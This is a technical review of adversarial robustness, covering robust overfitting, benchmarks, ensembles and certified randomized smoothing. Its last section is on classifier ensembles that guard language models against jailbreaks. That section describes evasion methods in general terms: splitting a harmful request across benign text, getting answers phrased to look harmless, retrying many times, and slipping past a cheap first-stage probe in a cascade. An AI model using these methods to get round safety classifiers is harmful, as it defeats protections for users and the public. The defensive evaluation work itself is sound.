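Training without an attack also avoids overfitting to one. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained on clean images alone, with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. Their Swin transformer reached 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training with three-step PGD. Their method used about 60% as much computation and never showed the collapse. However, it needs smooth activation functions. A ResNet-50 reached 30.00% with GELU but only 6.82% with ReLU.

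### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter described a slower problem, robust overfitting, in 2020. Robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising, even when training and testing use the same strong attack. Monitoring PGD accuracy on training images therefore reveals catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting.

Their remedy is to attack a set of held-out images after each epoch and keep the weights with the best result. They found that this could match nearly all the gains that newer training methods had reported over PGD-based training. If the held-out images overlap with the final test set, the choice of epoch will inflate the reported accuracy.

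Other remedies make it harder for a network to memorise its training images. Properly learned smoothening (2021) averages the weights over training and trains the network on softened predictions. More varied training images also help. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares versions of a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Robust accuracy was 57.24% with the original training set, 66.24% with added synthetic images and 66.03% with added real ones. For a WideResNet-34-10, stronger random alterations of the training images raised robust accuracy from 52.42% to 55.56%.

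These remedies helped less against attacks the networks hadn't trained on. The synthetic images raised accuracy by 9.0 points against the training attack but by only 4.3 points on average against six others (from 29.39% to 33.65%).

An ensemble can suffer from robust overfitting even when its members are frozen, because the images a robust member was trained on are misleading examples for fitting a mixing network or searching for weights, as they were in adaptive smoothing. Fitting the network or weights on images that no member has trained on avoids the problem.

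### Other norms, budgets and kinds of change

OODRobustBench tests robust models under conditions that differ from their training. Li and colleagues ran 60,700 evaluations on 706 models. For models trained on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the six unseen attacks are:

- an ℓ∞ attack with a larger budget of 12/255;
- an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5;
- PPGD and LPA, which limit how different the image looks according to another neural network's features;
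- ReColor, which shifts the colours;
- StAdv, which moves pixels slightly to distort shapes.

The benchmark also repeats the training attack on shifted images, such as blurred, foggy or newly collected ones. Running AutoAttack so often would take too much compute, so Li and colleagues use a faster attack called MM5 for the norm-based tests. MM5 gives robust accuracies that are on average 0.16 points above AutoAttack's.

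Unseen attacks lowered robust accuracy by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained with an ℓ∞ budget, 42 points for those trained with an ℓ2 budget, and 22 points for ImageNet models. Models that resist the training attack better usually also resist other norms and larger budgets better. On CIFAR-10, however, robustness to the training attack has almost no correlation with robustness to LPA and StAdv, so a high RobustBench rank is almost no evidence that a model resists those two attacks.

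Li and colleagues also extend the linear trends to a model that resists the training attack perfectly. On CIFAR-10, such a model would have only 52% accuracy against the unseen attacks. No real model is close to perfect resistance, so this figure is a rough guide at best.

The table gives results for several CIFAR-10 models. The last column is the average over the six attacks.

| Model | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | Same attack, shifted images | Six other attacks |
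|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust WideResNet-70-16 | 93.2% | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| Adaptive smoothing with that network | 95.2% | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| WideResNet-34-20, adversarial training | 85.3% | 53.5% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| WideResNet-34-20 with hypersphere embedding | 85.1% | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on StAdv only | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| ResNet-50 trained on four attacks, average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 22.4% | 30.5% |
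| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The two WideResNet-34-20s are equally robust to the training attack but differ by 18 points on the other attacks. The difference comes from hypersphere embedding, which scales the features and weights of the last layer to a fixed length. CARD-Deck, an ensemble of compressed networks, led RobustBench's ranking for blur, noise and similar corruptions. It has almost no robustness to adversarial attacks, so testing on corruptions can't replace testing on attacks. The ResNet-50 trained on four attacks has an advantage in the last column because its training included some of the attacks tested there.

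Adaptive smoothing ranks first in the benchmark when the last two columns count equally. It gains 10.9 points over its robust member against the unseen attacks and loses 1.2 against the training attack. Bai and colleagues cite this as confirmation that mixing improves robustness to unfamiliar attacks.

There is good reason to doubt a gain that large. The mixing weight on CIFAR-10 never falls below 0.96, so whenever the robust model gives a wrong class a probability more than 0.042 above that of the correct class, the mixture is wrong too, whatever the standard model predicts. A real gain of 10.9 points would require many images on which an attack can fool the robust model but can't widen that gap beyond 0.042. It seems more likely that the attacks failed to find perturbations that exist.

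MM5, the attack on the seen norm, was also unusually weak against this model. The model's accuracy was 69.5% under MM5 and 68.06% under AutoAttack, a gap about four standard deviations above the benchmark's average. To check the result, a tester could run the unseen attacks on the robust member alone, continue until the wrong class leads by more than 0.042, and then test the resulting images on the mixture.

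### Members trained for different norms

Training one ensemble member for each norm seems to address the problem of unseen norms. The test is then accuracy against the union of attacks, where an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Average accuracy over attacks can hide a large weakness. If a model has 60% accuracy under each of three attacks, its accuracy against their union can be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

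If an ensemble has three members, trained for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets, only one of them has trained against ℓ1 attacks. If an ℓ1 attack fools the other two into the same wrong class, a majority vote is wrong. Averaging the probabilities also gives the wrong answer when those two are certain, because the wrong class gets at least two thirds of the total. The ℓ1 member, with a weight of one third, is in the same position as a robust model with a mixing weight below one half.

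Robustness partly carries over between norms, but that may not be enough. Suppose that each of three members is right on 50% of images under its own attack and on 30% under each of the others, and that their failures are independent. The majority vote is then right on 30% of images under every attack. Any member alone would do at least as well, and assuming independent failures is already optimistic.

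The ensemble could instead try to recognise the attack and use the matching specialist. This has the same weakness as attack detectors, since an attacker can target the component that chooses the specialist.

Averaging weights instead of outputs has also fallen short. The best CIFAR-10 model soup for these three norms was about five points less robust to the union of attacks than a single network trained on all three. Someone who needs robustness to several norms should probably train every member on all of them and use the ensemble to reduce the remaining errors.

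### Holding out whole attack families

Holding out one attack tests little if a close relative stays in training. PGD and APGD on the cross-entropy loss search in almost the same way, so they belong in one family. Attacks on the margin between classes, searches for the smallest perturbation, black-box searches, other norms and changes of colour or shape can each form another. With those groups, a builder can run the following check:

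1. Divide the images into one set for training the members, one for fitting the mixing weight or network, and one for the final test.
2. Choose a family to leave out, and fit the ensemble using only the others. This includes every choice of settings, since tuning on an attack is also a way of training on it.
3. Attack the finished ensemble with the family left out, using gradients through every part. Make perturbations against each member too, and try them on the ensemble.
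4. Fit a second version with that family included, and run the same attacks on it. The difference between the versions estimates the overfitting to attack methods.
5. Run the same attacks on the robust member alone. If the ensemble does worse, combining the models has lowered robustness to that family. If it does much better, look for gradient masking before believing the result.
6. Repeat with each family in turn. Report the lowest result and the accuracy against the union of all attacks, as well as the average.
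7. If a result leads to a change in the design, treat that family as seen from then on, and keep at least one family unused until the end.

Leaving out attack families takes little extra training for a mixture of frozen networks, because only the mixing weight or mixing network changes between versions. A same-role ensemble would need new members for every family left out. Such an ensemble can be tested with less training by holding out only the norms, budgets and types of change that adversarial training didn't use, and by comparing FGSM with many-step PGD on every member to rule out catastrophic overfitting.

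## Proving robustness with ensembles and randomized smoothing

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within some radius changes the classifier's prediction for a particular input, so no new attack can overturn it. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) points out that earlier diverse ensembles had been tested against existing attacks but not certified.

A certificate shows that the prediction stays the same within a certain radius of the input, but the prediction may still be wrong. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy. A network can be very hard to fool even if no one can prove it, and a network with a certificate for every input can still be fragile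 if the radii are tiny.

### Randomized smoothing step by step

Randomized smoothing can certify any classifier, however large, by classifying many noisy copies of each image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard procedure in 2019. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, run it as follows:

1. Choose a noise level σ. Make 100 copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The class that the classifier gives most often is the candidate answer, A.
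2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get the label A.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the label A. The bound is too high at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If p is above one half, return A with a certified ℓ2 radius of R = σ Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.841) is 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 85,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label A. The lower bound is then about 0.846, Φ⁻¹(0.846) is 1.02, and the certified radius is 0.51.

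The proof relies on the fact that, under Gaussian noise, moving the image a distance r lowers Φ⁻¹ of the top class's probability by at most r/σ for any classifier. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves this value at 1.02 − 0.6 = 0.42 or higher, a probability of at least 66%, so A is still the top class. At a length of 0.51, the guaranteed probability falls to 50% and another class could tie with A.

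Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify. In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) tested a smoothed ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy at radius 0 was 76% with σ = 0.25, 64% with σ = 0.5 and 42% with σ = 1. At radius 1, it was 0%, 15% and 11%.

*Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network to choose σ for each image. An attacker can target this network, like the mixing network in adaptive smoothing, so the method uses the median of the network's outputs over noisy copies of the image. That median has provable upper and lower limits under attack. The certified radius is the smallest for any σ between those limits, and there is no certificate if any σ in that range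 gives a wrong label or an abstention.

### Averaging the members before smoothing

Since the proof works for any classifier, the classifier in steps 1 and 2 can be an ensemble. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) proves the same radius formula for a weighted average of probabilities, even if the weights depend on the input. The formula gives an ensemble no advantage, so an ensemble gets a larger radius only if the top class wins on more of the noisy copies.

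Horváth and colleagues explain why it does. For one image, let z be the gap between a network's logits for the top class and for some other class. The network chooses the top class on a noisy copy if z is positive for every other class. Noise makes z vary from copy to copy. Now average the logits of k similar networks, and let ζ be the correlation between two networks' values of z. The mean of z stays the same, but its variance changes by the factor

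variance with k members / variance with one = (1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

which approaches ζ as k grows. The formula follows from adding up k variances and k(k − 1) covariances and dividing by k². Horváth and colleagues apply it separately to the variation caused by the noise and to the variation between training runs.

With two classes and normally distributed z, the probability of the top class is Φ(mean/standard deviation), so the radius is σ times that ratio. If one network's z has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and σ and ζ are both 0.5, its radius is 0.50. The radius rises to 0.61 for an ensemble of three such networks and 0.67 for ten, but it stays below 0.71 however many are added. If the mean of z is negative, averaging makes the ensemble choose the wrong class more consistently.

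Drawing more noisy copies only brings the lower bound p closer to the true probability. Horváth and colleagues calculated that, for one CIFAR-10 image, using 50 networks instead of one would raise the expected radius by 191%, while giving the single network 50 times as many noisy copies would raise it by 28%.

### Measured gains

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 for one ResNet-110 and for ten that differ only in their random seed. Gaussian training adds noise to the training images. Consistency training also penalises predictions that vary between noisy copies, and SmoothAdv uses adversarial training against the smoothed classifier. Misclassified images count as 0 in the average radius.

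| Training | Average radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.535 → 0.648 | 65.8 → 69.0% | 42.2 → 49.8% | 22.0 → 29.8% | 10.8 → 15.0% |
| Consistency | 0.708 → 0.756 | 63.2 → 65.0% | 48.8 → 49.4% | 36.0 → 38.6% | 22.4 → 26.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.707 → 0.730 | 52.6 → 52.4% | 46.0 → 45.8% | 37.2 → 38.8% | 28.0 → 30.4% |

The average radius grew by 21% with Gaussian training, 7% with Consistency and 3% with SmoothAdv, so the better-trained networks gained less. Accuracy at radius 0, which is close to clean accuracy, rose in two cases and barely changed in the third. These results come from 500 test images, so differences of one or two percentage points are weak evidence by themselves.

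On ImageNet, with σ = 1, an ensemble of three Consistency-trained ResNet-50s had an average certified radius of 1.108, compared with 1.022 for a single network, and its accuracy at radius 0 was 44.6%, up from 43.2%. An ensemble of three SmoothAdv networks also had a larger average certified radius than a single network, but its accuracy at radius 0 was two percentage points lower.

Ensembles also beat larger single networks. With Gaussian training, three ResNet-20s beat one ResNet-110, although together they had only 47% as many parameters. With Consistency training, five were enough, with 79% as many. These comparisons control for size better than most tests of ensembles under attack. *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) uses one network with five output heads that share its earlier layers, which saves more computation. In some settings, this network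 beat ten separate ones.

### Training smoothed members to be diverse

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, found that three ordinary smoothed networks were only slightly better than one. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.5, certified accuracy rose from 21.9% to 24.2%. To find out what would help more, they derived conditions for a weighted average to be robust. Let mⱼ be member j's probability for the correct class minus its probability for some wrong class, and let the weights wⱼ add up to 1. The ensemble is robust within radius r if, for every wrong class,

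‖ Σ wⱼ ∇mⱼ ‖ ≤ (1/r) Σ wⱼ mⱼ − βr

where β limits how fast each member's gradients can change. If the left side exceeds (1/r) Σ wⱼ mⱼ + βr for any wrong class, the ensemble isn't robust within r. Large margins raise the right side, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel on the left. If β is 0 and two members each have a margin of 0.5 and a gradient of length 1, the certified radius is 0.5 when the gradients are parallel and 0.71 when they are at right angles.

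As with the earlier bounds on transfer, the result is of little use for ordinary networks because their β is so large. Averaging a member's probabilities over Gaussian noise reduces β to at most 2/σ², but since a margin can't exceed 1, the condition still can't certify any radius above 0.71σ. Checking the condition would also require the gradient of the smoothed probabilities, and the number of noisy copies needed to estimate that gradient grows in proportion to the number of input values. Yang and colleagues consider this too much computation, so they use the condition to design the training and certify the finished ensemble by counting the classes it predicts on noisy copies.

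Their method, diversity-regularized training (DRT), adds two terms to the loss, one to encourage diverse gradients and one to encourage large margins. An ensemble of three networks trained this way reached a certified accuracy of 30.3% at radius 1.5 and 20.3% at radius 2.0. The best previous results they cite are 24.2% and 16.0%.

Diversity probably accounts for only part of that gain. DRT starts from networks already trained for robustness, and such networks do well without DRT. In Horváth and colleagues' tests, a single SmoothAdv network had 28.0% certified accuracy at radius 1.5, and an ensemble of ten without diversity training had 30.4%. DRT does need fewer members to reach about the same accuracy. Yang and colleagues call it lightweight, but the 2022 multi-head paper objects that it trains fully trained networks for another 150 epochs and needs extra memory for the gradient term.

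### Weighted ensembles and CEAR

Smoothed weighted ensembling (SWEEN) combines networks that are already trained. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (2020) defines the ensemble as Σ wₖfₖ(x), with weights that add up to 1, and chooses the weights by minimising the smoothed ensemble's loss on the training data. Averaging over noise and over members can happen in either order, because both are linear. The order matters if, as in the standard procedure, the ensemble converts its averaged output for each noisy copy into a single label before the labels are counted. Horváth and colleagues argue that SWEEN, which they treat as an ensemble of smoothed classifiers, doesn't retain strong certificates for individual inputs.

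CEAR, the 2026 method by Sadig and colleagues, trains five networks on softened labels from teacher networks, with a different softening temperature for each member. The training noise also varies around a base level. To combine the members, CEAR uses one of two rules:

- The geometric median is the list of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the members' lists. A minority of badly wrong members has limited influence on it.
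- The weighted version averages the probabilities and gives more weight to members with higher certified accuracy on validation images.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25.

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One smoothed network | 76% | 37% | 22% |
| SWEEN | 77% | 46% | 30% |
| CEAR without variable noise, geometric median | 79% | 51% | 31% |
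| CEAR, weighted | 76% | 49% | 36% |
| CEAR, geometric median | 72% | 45% | 33% |

The version of CEAR without variable noise has the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.5 (51%), but full CEAR does better at larger radii. On TinyImageNet, with σ = 0.125 and a radius of 0.3, the weighted version certified 26%, compared with 18% for SWEEN and 13% for a single network.

However, these baselines are weak. With σ = 0.5, the best version of CEAR certified 25% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0. Horváth and colleagues' single Consistency-trained network, which has the same ResNet-110 architecture, certified 36.0%. CEAR's table also lists 5% at radius 2.0 for one version. That entry needs checking, because 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 1.9 at this σ, and every other entry at radius 2.0 is 0.

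Sadig and colleagues also report that attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 succeeded on 46.00% of CIFAR-10 images against weighted CEAR, compared with 96.56% against the single network. But the attacker targeted only one CEAR member at a time, whereas it targeted the single network directly. CEAR also adds noise at test time to hide its gradients, so it should be tested with an adaptive attack. Masked gradients don't affect the certificates, which are based on class counts.

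Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, prove a different kind of guarantee for a classifier that takes a majority vote over random changes to both the image and the weights of one network, rather than over separately trained models. With high probability over the choice of training data, its error rate on new data under any perturbation within a certified radius is at most a penalty plus its error rate on the training data, where correct predictions that fall short of a required margin also count as errors. The penalty and the radius both depend partly on the weights' spectral norms, which measure how much each layer can stretch its input. The paper therefore adds a training term that makes the weight vectors within a layer less similar, and reports better certified robustness with little extra training time.

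### When an ensemble certifies less than its members

Some networks can be certified robust without sampling. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input a distance r changes its output by at most Lr. If every class score is L-Lipschitz, the prediction can't change within a radius equal to the gap between the top two scores divided by 2L. *Boosting Certified ℓ∞ Robustness with EMA Method and Ensemble Model* (2021) proves that a weighted average of 1-Lipschitz functions is also 1-Lipschitz, so an ensemble of such networks can be certified the same way.

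An ensemble's certified radius can still be smaller than those of its members. For example, an ensemble might have two equally weighted members with L = 1, one giving two classes the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the other giving them 0.1 and 0.9. Each member has a certified radius of 0.4, but their average gives both classes 0.5, so the ensemble's radius is 0.

*Certifying Ensembles* (Petrov, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) shows that an ensemble may certify every perturbation that any of its members certifies, and others too. It may also fail to certify perturbations that all of its members certify, and in the worst case it certifies none. This worst case can arise only when the members disagree about the class, because if they all choose the same one, they and their average still choose it within the smallest of their certified radii. The paper also finds that the possible gain from ensembling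 shrinks as the members become more robust. Horváth and colleagues' results are consistent with this, although their certificates come from sampling.

Petrov and colleagues obtain larger certificates by using the gradients' directions as well as their lengths. Using the difference between two class scores instead of each score separately also helps. In one of their examples, the input is a single number and the two scores initially differ by 0.2. The scores have slopes of 0.1 and 0.3 up to a certain point and 1.1 and 1.3 beyond it. Treating the scores separately certifies changes from −0.25 to 0.17. But their difference always has a slope of 0.2, which certifies every change below 1, including all negative ones.

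Switching between members can invalidate a certificate. A cascade tries its members in order and returns the first certified prediction, along with its certificate. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) warns that this certificate is unsound for the cascade. Suppose the first member can't certify an image, so the cascade returns the second member's label with a certified radius of 0.5. At a perturbed image 0.1 away, the first member may certify a different label, which the cascade would then return.

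### The certified radius of a mixed classifier

A mixed classifier keeps the robust member's prediction as long as that member's margin is at least (1 − α)/α. To certify the mixture, it is enough to find how much an attacker can change the image before the margin could fall below this threshold, so the standard member needs no certificate.

First suppose that the robust member's probability for each class i is Lipschitz with constant Lᵢ. Let y be its predicted class. A perturbation of length r can lower h_y by at most L_y r and raise hᵢ by at most Lᵢr, so the gap stays above the threshold within

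r = min over i ≠ y of [ h_y − hᵢ − (1 − α)/α ] / (L_y + Lᵢ)

which is the radius that Bai and colleagues prove. If all the constants equal L, the standard member costs exactly (1 − α)/(2αL) of radius on every image. Images with less radius than that to lose get no certificate.

If the robust member uses randomized smoothing, its probabilities averaged over the noise have a Lipschitz constant of √(2/π)/σ. Bai and colleagues also prove a larger radius for this case. With j as the runner-up class, it is

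r = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(αh_y) − Φ⁻¹(αh_j + 1 − α) ]

This formula is still overcautious. It applies the fact about Gaussian noise to the scaled probabilities αh_y and αh_j + 1 − α as if they could take any value from 0 to 1. Applying the same fact to h_y and h_j themselves shows that the mixture is safe for every r with

Φ( Φ⁻¹(h_y) − r/σ ) − Φ( Φ⁻¹(h_j) + r/σ ) ≥ (1 − α)/α

The table compares the three radii for σ = 0.5, h_y = 0.95 and h_j = 0.05.

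| Mixing weight α | Lipschitz radius | Bai and colleagues' smoothing formula | Direct smoothing condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (robust member alone) | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

With α = 0.8, the standard member costs 57% of the radius by the published smoothing formula but only 19% by the direct condition.

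Bai and colleagues tested their two formulas on CIFAR-10 with a standard ResNet-152 and several smoothed models. They compared each mixture with a single smoothed model that used less noise and had the same clean accuracy. With the Lipschitz formula, the mixtures certified more images at large radii and fewer at small ones. With the smoothing formula, the single model could certify more images. They attribute this to smoothed models' low confidence under large perturbations, but the formula is probably also responsible, because its conservative estimate shrinks only the mixture's radii. They used averages over 10,000 noisy copies without confidence bounds, so the radii are estimates, not strict proofs.

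Adding a standard member can't raise certified accuracy if the robust member stays the same. Images that only the standard member gets right count towards clean accuracy but never receive a certificate. Any gain in certified accuracy has to come from using a robust member with more noise, with the standard member restoring the clean accuracy lost to that noise.

Adversarial training doesn't provide a certificate, but Bai and colleagues used PGD to estimate how much the probabilities of a TRADES network change within 8/255. The average change was at most about 0.125 per class. A margin that shrinks this slowly helps to explain why mixtures resist attacks, but the estimate doesn't prove robustness, since a stronger attack might find a larger change.

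### Certified and attacked accuracy

For the same model, norm and budget, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. The gap can be wide. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74, so a certificate at radius 1.75 covers it. The best ensemble Horváth and colleagues tested with σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 25.0% at that radius. The RobustBench leader, a different model, has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The difference is partly because the ℓ2 ball also contains perturbations that exceed the ℓ∞ budget.

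Smoothing also lowers clean accuracy far more than adversarial training now does. With σ = 0.5, the ensembles in that test had between 52% and 69% accuracy at radius 0, compared with 93.68% clean accuracy for the RobustBench leader. Averaging ten members raised accuracy at radius 0 by at most about three points.

Certifying one image takes 100,100 runs of a single network, or about a million for an ensemble of ten. Horváth and colleagues reduce this number when the required radius is known in advance. They classify 100 noisy copies, then 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000, and stop as soon as the counts show whether the radius can be certified. Each stage uses a stricter confidence level to keep the overall error rate the same. They also skip the other five members on any copy where the first five agree. Together, these changes made certifying ten networks 67 times faster at radius 0.25 with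 σ = 0.25, and 12 times faster at radius 1.5 with σ = 0.5. The ensemble then takes less time than one network with the standard procedure, though a single network can use the staged sampling too.

Sadig and colleagues report that one network takes 33 seconds on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and CEAR takes 162 to 171 seconds. Those times can't include full certification with 100,000 noisy copies per image, which would take a billion runs of the single network. For each image, a mixed classifier with a smoothed member needs thousands of runs of that member and one run of the standard member. If it uses a Lipschitz member instead, it needs only two runs.

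## Ensembles of classifiers that guard language models

Companies that offer large language models often surround them with classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Attackers respond with jailbreaks, prompts written to get a harmful answer past both the classifiers and the model's own training to refuse. Operators can combine several classifiers, but as with images, they need to know whether the members fail on the same inputs and how often the combination wrongly blocks harmless ones.

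### What replaces the perturbation budget and clean accuracy

Prompts have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, so an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt as long as the model still gives a harmful answer the attacker can use. *Position* (2025) argues that such problems are less clearly defined than those involving small image perturbations, and harder to solve and evaluate.

Attackers succeed more often when they can make more attempts. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent 100 undisguised harmful requests to Vicuna, an open model with weak safety training. With five attempts per request, 58% of the requests succeeded at least once, and with 80 attempts, 98% did. Disguising a request can work against the attacker by making the model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic,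 found that two jailbreaks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

It is also harder to judge whether an attack on a language model succeeded than whether an image was mislabeled. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to classify answers as harmful or not, and its classification changed in 4.7% of cases when they gave it the same answer twice.

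For classifiers that guard language models, false refusals are the equivalent of lost clean accuracy. If any member of an ensemble can refuse a request on its own, adding members can increase the number of false refusals but never reduce it. If the ensemble averages its members' scores instead, developers can keep the refusal rate fixed by adjusting one threshold.

### A probe and a classifier together

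Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers defeated it by scattering a harmful request across benign-looking text, or by having the model answer in terms that looked harmless when read without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", a fine-tuned language model that reads the answer together with the prompt.

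They also trained a linear probe, a classifier that needs much less computation. As the guarded model processes each token (a word or part of one), it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. The probe takes a weighted sum of these and outputs a logit for harmfulness. During training, they averaged the logits over 16 tokens so that a single odd token wouldn't trigger a refusal. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

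The ensemble averages the two logits:

z = α z_probe + (1 − α) z_classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe and two external classifiers, alone and in combination, on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations. The probe alone missed about 1.4% of attacks. An external classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better, and one about a third of its size did worse than the probe. Together, the probe and the Haiku classifier missed substantially fewer attacks than either alone. Combining the two external classifiers brought only a modest gain, although it used more compute.

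Cunningham and colleagues chose α on the test data, which usually flatters a result, but equal weights were already close to the best for this pair. The variance argument for smoothed ensembles explains why. If both members separate harmful from harmless exchanges equally well, and their logits have equal variance and correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the variance by

1 − 2α(1 − α)(1 − ρ)

which is smallest at α = 0.5 for any ρ below 1. If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 0.750 with equal weights, 0.753 with α = 0.55 and 0.790 with α = 0.7, so small departures from equal weights hardly matter. The probe and the Haiku classifier were about equally effective, and their scores had a lower rank correlation than those of the two external classifiers. This supports the lesson from image ensembles that members help each other more when their errors differ. However, the attacks were a fixed set that nobody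 had adapted to the new pair.

### Running the cheap classifier first

In the production system, the probe checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then judges those exchanges by a weighted average of the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. On the fixed set of attacks, a cascade of this kind was more robust than the Haiku classifier alone and used a hundredth of its compute.

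The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
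| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small external classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the third system, the first classifier ran on all traffic and used 77% of the compute, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second. With the probe, the first stage uses almost no compute and passes on only 5.5% of traffic. That reduces the total compute from 27.8 to 27.8 × 0.23 × 0.55, or about 3.5.

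The gain in robustness is less certain. If the last system were no more robust than the first, red-teamers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The guarded models, some of the questions and the rewards for red-teamers also changed between tests. The vulnerability counts are not clear evidence that the last system is more robust than the third, but the last system uses an eighth of the compute with no visible loss of robustness. In about 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

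Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for the original system. The drop is only about a third compared with the first system in the table, and the second and third systems refused less. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

In a cascade, unlike in a full ensemble, an attacker who fools the probe doesn't also have to fool the external classifier, because the classifier only runs on exchanges that the probe passes on. The low threshold for passing exchanges on reduces this risk but can't remove it.

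*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cascade at Google DeepMind for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe decides the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a language model. With about 8% of prompts sent on, the cascade had a lower error rate than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, so a cascade can make fewer errors on a test set without being much harder to attack.

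### How diverse layered safeguards are

Alotaibi and Ahmed's August 2026 study tests the assumption that different kinds of safeguard fail on different inputs. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B:

- a guard model with 8 billion parameters that classifies prompts and answers;
- two probes, which read different layers;
- two filters that look for unusual text;
- an added instruction that encourages refusal;
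- a method that alters copies of the prompt and takes a vote among the model's answers.

An automated attack that knew the defence then searched for jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests.

The usual diversity statistics assume that all classifiers receive the same inputs. But an attacker who adapts to each safeguard writes a different prompt for each, so the failures are compared by request rather than by prompt. Suppose two safeguards, attacked separately, fail on the same 70 of 100 requests. Their failures have a correlation of 1, which suggests no diversity, yet each might catch every jailbreak written for the other. The correlation measures whether the safeguards fail on the same requests, but it doesn't show whether one prompt can get past both.

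The correlation needs a baseline even when it is used to compare vulnerable requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice against the model with no safeguards, the successes of the two runs had an average correlation of 0.62. The 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, none of which the researchers could distinguish from that baseline. Much of the overlap arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Adjusting for this reduced the pairs' average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171.

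Testing all the safeguards on the same prompts can mislead too. One text filter and one probe had a correlation of 1 with each other and with the undefended model, because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the undefended model in every such comparison.

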